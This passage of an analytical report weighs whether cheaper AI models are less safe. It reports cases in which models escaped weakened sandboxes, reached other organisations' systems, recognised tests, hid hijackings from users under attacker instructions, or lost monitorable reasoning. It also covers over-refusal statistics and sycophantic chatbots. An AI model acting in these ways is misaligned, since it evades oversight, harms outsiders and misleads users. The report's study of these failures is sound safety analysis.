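This is the best evidence that a cheaper model from the same developer can be less safe, but differences between developers were larger. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a frontier model when it came out, had the highest attack success rate at 8.5 percent, more than six times Haiku's. Kimi K2 scored about the same as Gemini on a science test, but its rate was only 4.8 percent. Across all the models, more capable ones had slightly lower rates, but the correlation was weak and could be due to chance (*r* = −0.31, *p* = 0.3). Dziemian and colleagues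 conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

They then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Only 2.5 percent worked on Opus 4.5, compared with 53 percent on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Attacks that had originally beaten Opus worked on 44 to 81 percent of tries against the other models, but none that had beaten Qwen worked on Opus. An attacker who beats the strongest model can therefore probably use the same attack on weaker ones, although this comparison included only 44 attacks on Opus.

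Real attackers should expect lower success rates than these, because contestants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack. Even so, a 1 percent success rate matters for an agent that reads thousands of outside messages a day.

CAISI's own tests suggest Chinese models have improved here as well. In 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions. In 2026, none of the public attacks that CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system kept refining the attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones.

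### Honesty

NIST reports that, on politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. That is a failure of honesty, but low price is an unlikely cause. CAISI's evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English. The model was the same in both languages, so its size and price can't explain the difference. The developer's legal and political environment is a more likely explanation.

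In the hijacking contest, the cheaper Claude models were more likely to leave the user deceived after attackers got them to carry out a harmful action. In those cases, Haiku 4.5's final answer also met the contest's criteria, which always included hiding the attack from the user, 41.9 percent of the time, compared with 37.1 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and 23.7 percent for Opus 4.5. The models were following an attacker's instructions, though, which isn't the same as deceiving users unprompted. Dziemian and colleagues also found no consistent pattern across developers.

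### Misbehaviour in long autonomous tasks

An agent working alone for a long time can also cause damage that nobody asked for. To test for this, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and measured how often its models used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios and the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

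That makes the expensive model look about twelve times as bad. But its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in only 3.1 percent of scenarios, about the same as Opus 5.5. Anthropic's changes between the two versions of Mythos mattered far more than the difference between Mythos and Opus. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 also became better at finding software flaws, so the improvement didn't require a less capable model.

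Some of the improvement could be due to the model recognising the test. Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. If stronger models are better at this, tests could make them look safer than cheap models that behave the same way in real use.

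Real incidents at least partly avoid that problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Security Affairs' *A New Claude’s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* attributes the behaviour partly to recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to complete the assigned task. The models didn't try to hide what they had done.

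Anthropic then recreated these situations to test newer models. The rate of severely harmful actions fell from 82 percent to between 31 and 33 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 was substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all of Anthropic's cyber tests, but was about as likely to do serious harm in these scenarios.

The rates are high because the scenarios copy situations in which a model had already gone wrong. Anthropic also scanned about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, reinforcement learning and other sources. It reviewed the 9.2 million that the first scan had flagged for signs of internet access and found no other case of similar severity. This search doesn't measure how often such failures happen in customers' ordinary work. The incidents still left Anthropic less certain, and it raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to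 "low" in the system card for Mythos 5.1.

There is much less evidence of this kind for the cheap models that lead OpenRouter's rankings. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 covers whether the model helps people who ask for an attack and whether outsiders can hijack it, but not whether it would break into a system without anyone wanting it to. So the finding that a frontier model behaved worst may partly reflect which models have been tested for this behavior.

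### What changes along with price

GLM-5.2 differs from a frontier Claude model in developer, country, openness of weights and filters as well as price, and often in release date and size. If GLM-5.2 scores worse, the comparison can't show which of these differences caused it.

Even the price difference is less clear than price lists suggest. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost anywhere from 53 percent less to 41 percent more than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark. So if DeepSeek's model tests as less safe, that doesn't necessarily mean the cheaper model is less safe.

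Comparing models from one developer removes most of these complications. The table shows how often Claude models failed, with a lower number being safer.

| Test | Cheaper model | More expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking contest | Haiku 4.5: 1.3% | Opus 4.5: 0.5% |
| Recreated security incidents | Opus 5: 31–33% | Mythos 5.1: 31–33% |
| Weakened sandbox, older Mythos | Opus 5.5: 3.3% | Mythos 5: 39% |
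| Weakened sandbox, newer Mythos | Opus 5.5: 3.3% | Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |

The cheaper model did worse in one row, much better in another and about the same in the other two. The 39 percent for Mythos 5 probably reflects that version more than expensive models in general, because the newer version's result is so different. In the hijacking contest, Amazon's cheaper Nova 2 Lite resisted attacks better than Nova 1 Premier, an older model from a higher tier.

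Most of these numbers, however, are for models from one company, Anthropic, which also ran three of the four comparisons. Anthropic may train its small models more carefully than other developers do. The results would be different for a developer that saved money by skipping safety training for its budget model. The comparisons show that a cheap model can be nearly as safe as an expensive one, but not that cheap models generally are.

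If buyers choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, and those models have weaker safeguards, then weaker safeguards will spread even if the cause is their developers' priorities rather than their low price. This seems a serious possibility among OpenRouter's customers, who now send most of their tokens to Chinese models. The American companies in Ramp's data have mostly moved to cheaper models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so comparisons between models in the same family are a better guide for them.

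The fix depends on the cause. If small models were inherently unsafe, buyers would have to pay more for safety, but if weak safeguards come from a developer's choices, buyers could have a model that is both cheap and safer.

### Harm per failure and number of uses

A failure rate alone doesn't say how much harm a model does. The expected harm is roughly

*N* × *p* × *s*,

where *N* is the number of occasions on which the model could fail, *p* is the chance that it does and *s* is the average harm from each failure. Weaker models often have a higher *p* but a lower *s*.

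*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 didn't stop it from attempting exploits or other offensive operations. But it was worse at them than the most capable models. On 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of 10 attempts. The two best closed models, with their filters switched off, did so in six and seven of 10.

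Suppose criminals ask each model for 1,000 such attacks. Kimi K3 attempts all of them and completes 10 percent, or 100 attacks. A frontier model's filters stop 95 percent of the requests, and the model completes 65 percent of the remaining 50, or about 33 attacks. The weaker model is therefore about three times as dangerous per request. If the filters let through more than about 15 percent of requests, the frontier model is more dangerous.

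Ten attempts are too few to estimate success rates precisely, and the simulated network had no active defenders. But the example shows why neither refusals nor capability alone can establish whether cheaper models are less safe.

For accidents, the number of uses matters more. At the hijacking rates for Haiku and Opus, a million attempts on each would succeed 13,000 times against Haiku and 5,000 times against Opus. If each Opus hijacking does one unit of damage, and each Haiku hijacking does half a unit because Haiku is less competent, Haiku would cause 6,500 units and Opus 5,000, a difference of 30 percent. If Haiku's low price also led people to run ten times as many agents, and attacks grew in proportion, Haiku would cause 65,000 units, or 13 times as much damage as Opus.

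Most of that increase comes from extra use, which also brings extra benefits. When a buyer replaces an expensive agent with a cheap one and uses it the same amount, the increase is only 30 percent. The distinction matters because cheap models have often added to total usage, as Gemini 2.0 Flash seems to have done in 2025.

This multiplication works less well for catastrophic harm, because if a model can't carry out a very damaging attack, using it more often won't change that. But tests rarely establish that a model can't do something. A model that succeeds on none of 41 flaws could still have a true success rate of up to about 7 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

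The limit can also disappear within months. In August 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the open-weight successor to GLM-5.2. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that in Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent at finding and confirming security flaws, slightly above the 83.8 percent for Mythos 5. At turning flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4 percent against 78.0 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic lets only approved organisations use Mythos, while anyone can download GLM-5.3.

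### What open weights change

After selling access to a closed model, the developer can still monitor requests, suspend accounts, strengthen its filters or withdraw the model. Anthropic's arrangement for Fable and Mythos depends on this control, because the company decides which customers get the looser safeguards.

Once people can download a model's parameters, its developer loses most of these powers. CAISI points out that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist jailbreaks. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained-in refusals intact, so a determined person could get at least as much out of the model as CAISI's tests did. Distillation and fine-tuning can also affect refusals, so each new version may behave differently from the one CAISI tested.

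The developer also can't see what people do with the model. Anthropic found its fourth security incident only because it had stored the transcripts and could search them. Nobody could run a similar search over copies of GLM-5.2 on thousands of private servers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, but much of this use is hard to track. It also warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how these models behave. A company that hosts an open-weight model can add filters and keep logs, but a user who dislikes them can switch hosts or run the model at home.

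Open weights have safety benefits too. Defenders can use them without a developer's permission, which matters when a filter blocks defensive work as if it were an attack. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, gives an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as an example and argues that closed models aren't inherently safer. The incident shows that a refusal can reduce safety, but one incident can't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers.

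A model's popularity affects accidents and deliberate misuse differently. Accidents increase with ordinary use, so every support desk that switches to a more easily hijacked model adds to them. Misuse depends more on whether a capable open-weight model exists, because a criminal can download one that hardly anybody else uses. An honest company's use of GLM-5.2 therefore affects misuse mainly if the demand leads a developer to release the next, more capable model with open weights too.

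## What safeguards cost in money, speed and capability

The market can select against safety only to the extent that safeguards make models more expensive, slower, less capable or more likely to refuse requests. These drawbacks are called the alignment tax. Without them, buyers who shop on price would have no reason to leave developers that use safeguards.

Part of the tax is a fixed cost, because a developer pays for research, testing and safety training however many tokens it sells. Filters and monitoring add a cost to each request. If the fixed cost is *F*, the developer sells *N* tokens and filtering costs *c* per token, the money part of the tax is

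*F*/*N* + *c*

per token. Lost capability and wrong refusals show up elsewhere, as a lower *R*, the chance that an attempt succeeds. A late release costs the developer sales.

The measured drawbacks of safeguards vary widely. A good filter adds about 1 percent to the cost of running a large model, while crude safety training can halve a model's score on reasoning tests.

### Fixed costs when prices fall

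Suppose a developer spends $200 million a year on safety and sells 10¹⁵ tokens a year. Safety then costs $0.20 per million tokens, about 29 percent of the $0.68 that American businesses were paying on average in early September 2026. A developer with the same safety budget and ten times the sales would spend $0.02 per million tokens, or about 3 percent. For comparison, OpenRouter would handle about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ tokens in a year at its late November 2026 rate.

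The table shows what happens to the two developers as the price falls and their sales stay the same.

| Average price per million tokens | Safety's share of revenue, 10¹⁵ tokens | Safety's share of revenue, 10¹⁶ tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $1.15 (March 2026) | 17% | 1.7% |
| $0.68 (September 2026) | 29% | 2.9% |
| $0.34 | 59% | 5.9% |
| $0.20 | 100% | 10% |

The fall in price from March to September costs the small developer another 12 cents of every dollar and the large one about 1 cent. It also changes how much each could lower its price by giving up safety work. At $0.68, the small developer could cut its price by 29 percent, enough for customers to notice, while the large one could cut its price by only 3 percent.

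Growth can offset this. Spending on OpenRouter rose several-fold during 2026 even as prices fell, so a developer that kept its share of that spending would have found a fixed safety budget much easier to fund. Developers of open-weight models benefit less from growth, since other companies can host their models and keep the revenue.

But a small developer may not need $200 million. The training itself can cost very little. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports teaching a 32-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests in at most 15 minutes on eight chips, which would cost less than $8 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. Testing costs more. Testers spent about 1,736 hours trying to break Anthropic's latest filter, which would cost roughly $350,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. The largest expense is probably the staff who work out what to train and test, but a small developer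 can copy some of their published methods for free.

### Filters and monitoring

Anthropic uses constitutional classifiers, separate models that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased the computing needed to answer requests by 23.7 percent. It also raised the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

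Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the filter cheaper in much the same way as a cascade of models saves money. A probe, which is a simple calculation on numbers the protected model has already produced, checks every exchange with almost no extra computing. It passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a stronger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system needs 3.5 percent of the computing that the previous generation of classifiers used. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the system's total cost at roughly 1 percent of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

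The new system flagged 0.05 percent of queries during a month of real traffic. Anthropic describes this as an 87 percent drop from the original 0.38 percent, but the redesign probably accounts for only part of the drop. When Cunningham and colleagues measured a previous-generation system themselves, it flagged 0.073 percent.

Price competition gives developers little reason to remove a filter that adds 1 percent to the cost of running Opus 4. Removing it would let a developer undercut its rivals by about a cent on the dollar, in a year when OpenAI cut the price of one model by 80 percent. The filter would add a larger percentage to the cost of a cheap model, because nearly all of its cost comes from the second classifier, whose size doesn't depend on the model it protects. If the protected model cost a tenth as much to run as Opus 4, the same filter would add about 10 percent. A developer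 could reasonably skip it if the cheap model knew too little to help build a weapon, but that reason disappears as cheap models improve.

Monitoring agents for their own misbehaviour takes far more computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that it takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as the activity being monitored. OpenAI also starts with probes that need little computing, but then sends suspicious cases to increasingly powerful automated investigators. These check an agent's actions and reasoning for signs of data theft, sabotage or unauthorised access, which is a much broader search than one for weapons advice.

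The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a spokesperson told The Register the 20 percent applies to internal research. The monitoring is therefore more like a fixed cost than a charge on each customer's request. If monitored research used a quarter of a developer's computing, for example, the monitoring would add 5 percent to the total.

### Reasoning lost to safety training

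Early evidence suggested that training a model to behave well reduced its capability only slightly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on human feedback. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The fine-tuned models were also more truthful and less toxic, and their scores on standard language tests barely fell.

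Later studies found larger losses. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an existing model trained to reason step by step, on 1,000 refusals of harmful requests. They made one version using refusals with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and another using refusals that followed lengthy reasoning. The table gives average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of harmful requests that produced a harmful answer.

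| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With abrupt refusals added | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With reasoned refusals added | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on abrupt refusals made the model very safe, but it then scored lower than it had before it learned to reason. Training on reasoned refusals lowered its score by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the requests. Another model, LIMO, lost 8 points on a science test after training on reasoned refusals and became no safer.

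A likely cause of the lost reasoning ability is that the safety examples differ in style from the model's own writing. Developers often take them from another model, so the model being trained has to change its style of reasoning as well as its behaviour. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests this by rewriting the examples in the style of the model being trained. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2 percent with Huang and colleagues' abrupt refusals and by 21.2 percent with another dataset, while the models stayed about as safe. Models lost more reasoning ability when the examples were further from their own style.

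Another remedy changes the training steps. Let *s* be the direction in which safety training would move the model's parameters, and *r* the direction that would most improve its reasoning. A small step of size η along *s* changes reasoning performance by about

η(*s* · *r*).

If *s* · *r* is negative, the step makes reasoning worse. The developer can remove the part of the step that does the damage and use

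*s*′ = *s* − (*s* · *r* / |*r*|²) *r*

instead. Now *s*′ · *r* is zero, so to a first approximation the step leaves reasoning alone. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) also uses this kind of projection. The guarantee covers small steps only, and if the two directions conflict strongly, little of the safety training survives.

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined projection with training on ordinary reasoning problems. Their 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while its average on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests fell from 65.5 to 64.8. The 1.5-billion and 14-billion-parameter models improved slightly on those tests. A 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 lost 1.3 points on a general knowledge test.

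Reviews of the field disagree about whether the tax can be eliminated. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss that safety training inevitably causes, and reports that the remedies available at the time still left a slight loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that the evidence doesn't justify assuming the loss is unavoidable. Newer results support *EvalSafetyGap*, at least for benchmark scores. A 30-point loss now looks like the result of a poor training method. But a developer in a hurry can still use a poor method and, as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) notes, developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques that are easy to add to their existing training.

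### Requests refused by mistake

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which benchmark scores can hide. Sun and colleagues tested their models on harmless requests that sound dangerous. The 7-billion-parameter model refused 5 percent of them before safety training, while the safety-trained version that had kept its reasoning ability refused 48 percent. Extra training on harmless requests lowered the rate to 22 percent but made the model slightly less safe. Training on STAR-1, the set of 1,000 safety examples that reduced other models' reasoning ability so little, led to wrong refusals 35 percent of the time in this comparison.

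Those rates are far higher than a typical customer would see, because the researchers chose requests that were easy to mistake for harmful ones. Still, they show how a model can become less useful without losing any knowledge. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) found the same gap between knowledge and usefulness in 26 models that answered questions about culture. Models with more alignment training refused more often, but were more accurate when they answered sensitive questions. Model size didn't predict how much usefulness was lost, so small models don't seem to lose more.

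Wrong refusals can cost a buyer more than the computing needed to run the filter. The support desk's mid-tier model costs 3 cents per ticket, and each failed ticket might cost $2 of an employee's time. The first constitutional classifiers would add 0.7 cents per ticket if the desk paid for them in proportion to their computing. They would add another 0.8 cents if they refused an extra 0.38 percent of tickets that the model would otherwise have solved. At the newer system's rates, computing would add 0.03 cents per ticket and refusals 0.1 cents. A real support desk would probably see fewer refusals, since few of its customers ask about chemistry, while a company that sells laboratory software might see many more.

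### Keeping reasoning readable

A monitor can read a reasoning model's chain of thought, the steps it writes out before answering, for signs of misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues scored monitors by multiplying the share of misbehaviour cases they flagged by the share of harmless cases they cleared. Random guessing scores 0.25. Monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only a model's actions and answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

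OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes how a developer can make its AI easier to monitor by running a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a large model that reasons little. The smaller model can reach similar capability but needs more computing in total. The developer also gives up a little capability if it would otherwise have used that computing for longer reasoning by the large model. OpenAI calls this loss a monitorability tax. Longer reasoning may also make customers wait longer.

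Cheap models can do well here. In tests without tools, the small o3-mini offered the best combination of readability and length, ahead of GPT-5. The danger comes from attempts to make reasoning cheaper. Guan and colleagues warn that penalising long reasoning during training rewards a model for compressing it, possibly into something people can't follow.

Looped models could make the problem much worse. A looped model passes its internal results through the same layers several times without writing anything down. Kahn (2026), writing in Fortune, reports studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing. If those savings held for a frontier model, a developer that refused to use loops would need two to ten times as much computing as a rival that used them. That increase would be far larger than the extra computing any filter or monitor requires.

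OpenAI used the technique in part of GPT-6 Astra. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had limited the loops to keep the reasoning legible, and that monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. But the model's system card reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Several experts told Kahn they worried most that other developers would follow OpenAI's example and go further.

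Customers are unlikely to object to loops, since they already see little of a model's reasoning and would notice only the lower price. Loops can also make a model harder to distil, which gives developers a second commercial reason to use them.

### The price of a late release

Delay can cost more than the safety work that causes it. In the earlier example, a developer spends $50 million on safety, and its monthly income drops from $100 million to $20 million once a cheap equivalent appears. If the equivalent arrives on a fixed date, releasing two weeks late costs the developer $50 million, as much as its safety budget. If rivals need the finished model to copy from, their version is also delayed by two weeks, and the developer loses only about $10 million in the first year.

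A developer that restricts work on one model can use some of the resources for other work in the meantime. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, the computing assigned to that class of model fell 59.2 percent within a week, but other classes received 17.2 percent more, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

### Safeguards that buyers want anyway

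The tax is zero or negative when safety training also makes a model better at its job. Ouyang and colleagues' training made a model follow instructions better and invent fewer facts, which made it both safer and more useful. In the support desk's calculation, such training raises *R*. If the desk's failures cost $2 each, training that lets the model solve one more ticket in 200 is worth a cent per ticket, a third of what the model costs to run. Resistance to hijacking lowers *A*, the expected cost of accidents to the desk, so a well-informed buyer would pay for it even if it made each ticket slightly more expensive.

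However, the 2022 result is weaker evidence about the alignment tax today than it seems, because Ouyang and colleagues compared their models with a raw GPT-3 that often ignored what users wanted. Every serious developer now trains its models to follow instructions, so the remaining question is how much further safeguards raise the price and reduce speed and capability. Some of those safeguards don't benefit the buyer. A support desk gets no benefit from a filter that stops someone else from designing a weapon, but it pays the extra fraction of a cent and puts up with the occasional wrong refusal.

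Price competition threatens these safeguards most, although a developer may still have its own reasons to pay for them. OpenAI, for example, expanded its monitoring after several of its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The monitoring protects outsiders, but the attack also harmed OpenAI, which had to stop some of its research while it rebuilt its security, at what it called "great cost and delays".

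## What buyers and users reward when asked or tested

Sales records show that a company moved to a cheaper model, but not whether it would have paid more for a safer one. Surveys and experiments can test this more directly. They suggest that people will pay to protect their own data, and that many prefer a chatbot that flatters them, up to a point. They reveal very little about what anyone would pay to protect outsiders.

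### What business buyers look for

Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, interviewed technology executives who were considering open-weight models. Fitz Nowlan of the software company SmartBear gave as reasons lower cost, faster responses and less dependence on an AI lab that might launch a competing product. The chief executive of Smartsheet, a work management software company, thought most software vendors were considering open-weight models as a hedge against volatile token prices. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said the most interested companies had enough traffic to care about costs or were in regulated industries, such as finance and health care, that want to keep data on their own computers.

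Some of them worried about the models' Chinese origin. Harman Kaur of Tanium, a cybersecurity and systems management company, said Chinese open-weight models tended to perform better but wasn't sure Tanium should provide them to its customers. Nowlan was less concerned, because political bias seemed unlikely to affect technical jobs such as choosing which software tool to use.

All these considerations are about the buyer's own costs, data and customers. In the support desk's calculation, they affect the price of an attempt, its chance of success or what the desk can expect accidents to cost it. Protecting the buyer's data can even conflict with protecting outsiders. For example, a bank that runs an open-weight model on its own computers keeps its customers' records in-house, but the developer can't monitor that copy for misuse.

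A few interviews can't show how common each concern is, especially in an article about open-weight models. Surveys by banks and AI vendors cover more companies, but they are weak evidence unless the sponsors disclose how they chose respondents and worded questions. The sponsors may also have a commercial interest in the answers, and a company that says it plans to use cheaper models may not do so.

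### What people would pay for privacy

In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) ran a choice experiment with 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Each participant chose six times between two hypothetical subscriptions, with the option of taking neither. The subscriptions varied at random in price, human review of the user's conversations, use of those conversations to train models, and sponsored content in answers.

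Zou, who works at a company called Profound, modelled the appeal of a plan as

β₁ × review + β₂ × training + β₃ × sponsorship + β₄ × price + chance.

Each of the first three terms counts only if the plan has the corresponding feature. Dividing a feature's coefficient by β₄ gives the price cut that would make up for it. The table shows the results and how often participants named each factor as the main reason for a choice.

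| What the plan offers | Value per month | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | 16% |
| A lower price | – | 38% |

People valued privacy more when the task was sensitive. They valued avoiding human review at $9.45 for tasks that weren't sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones.

These amounts are probably too high, because participants didn't have to pay them. More than 80 percent of users said they were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60 percent didn't know whether their assistant trained on what they wrote.

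Zou attributes the gap between concern and action mainly to this ignorance. People who knew their assistant's training policy used 0.34 more privacy tools, out of five, than otherwise similar people who didn't. Each additional point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more tools. These are correlations, and people who care about privacy may be more likely to look up the policy. But if Zou is right, clearer disclosure would lead buyers to reward privacy more, as the market for lemons model predicts.

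None of this evidence shows how much users would pay for other people's safety. Zou, for example, didn't offer a plan that was less useful to fraudsters. Human review, the feature users would pay most to avoid, can be a safeguard because a developer may need staff to read conversations when it investigates suspected misuse. A developer that promised never to let staff read conversations might please its customers but make other people less safe.

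A reputation for responsibility doesn't guarantee popularity. Among participants who ranked both providers for trustworthiness, 59 percent put Claude above ChatGPT, but ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 percent of users and Claude for 7 percent. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents, found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay for an agent. Among those willing to pay, people with greater trust were not willing to pay significantly more. Trust may therefore help a developer win customers without letting it charge them much more.

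### Experiments with flattering chatbots

A developer can also gain trust without deserving it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which took their side, or a version that disapproved of what they had done. Those who used the sycophantic version came away 25 percent more convinced that they were right and 10 percent less willing to make amends than those who used the other.

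Participants also rated sycophantic replies about 9 to 15 percent higher in quality across the three experiments. In two of them, including the one about real conflicts, participants trusted the sycophantic model 6 to 9 percent more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher.

The comparison probably exaggerates the demand for flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say in an earlier version of the paper that they told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people would prefer approval to that. They acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

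In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled chatbots: one that supported the user's views, one that stayed impartial and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent chose the supportive one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

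The preference for sycophantic chatbots seems to outlast their novelty. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of a sycophantic chatbot consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than users of a neutral one did. But the sycophantic chatbot's users were slightly less satisfied with their social lives, rating real-world interactions 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

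### How preferences get into a model

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested what happens when developers train a model on people's preferences. They started with a small open-weight model from Meta and a large set of answers that people had rated. For each pair of answers, the basic version of their training method lowers

−log σ(β log[*p*(*a*)/*p*₀(*a*)] − β log[*p*(*b*)/*p*₀(*b*)]).

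Here *a* is the answer the person preferred and *b* is the other one. *p* is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and *p*₀ is the probability that the original model gave it. The function σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the other. The formula doesn't include the person's reason for preferring *a*, so the model can learn any trait that preferred answers tend to share.

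The researchers then had 530 people from 52 countries talk to the original model and two retrained ones, without telling them which was which. One of the retrained models adapted to each user. People rated the retrained models about 4 and 6 points higher on a 100-point scale and, in hypothetical bids, offered $0.33 and $0.43 more a week for them. The retrained models were also half a point more sycophantic on a 10-point scale, more specific, wordier and more inclined to act like a friend.

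Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much the flattery mattered. With answer length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher. Half a point would therefore account for about

0.5 × 2.25 ≈ 1.1

points of the retrained models' advantage. The same sum for specificity gives 0.46 × 4.88, or about 2.2 points. People seem to have rewarded useful detail about twice as much as flattery, but training on their preferences increased both.

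### The limits of flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a limit to how much flattery people want. In the experiment, 1,500 participants made decisions on topics such as investing, public policy and sharing money. Some discussed their decisions with an ordinary chatbot, which already gave 63 percent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Others used a version that the researchers had told to be more sycophantic.

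Participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, although that difference could be due to chance. Using the newer GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o raised the share who wanted the same chatbot again by 5.6 points. Unlike the bids in *PRISM-X*, this choice had consequences, because the researchers gave some participants the chatbot they asked for.

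Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models from 17 companies. All of them favoured the user's side, but sycophancy showed no significant upward trend after 2024. If users had been steadily pushing developers toward flattery, one would expect an increase.

These results fit the earlier experiments if people like flattery up to a point and dislike it beyond that. Competition for users would then push models toward that point and keep them there. The subject may matter too, since people probably want support more when they quarrel with a friend than when they make an investment decision.

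The level of sycophancy that users like isn't necessarily good for them. Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to apologise, and it approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that, compared with using no chatbot, even an ordinary chatbot that flattered users moved them away from their initial leanings and made their answers more accurate on questions with a correct answer. A sycophantic adviser can evidently still be useful if it supplies enough facts and counterarguments.

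### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that was more sycophantic than users would accept. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models by rewarding answers on several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

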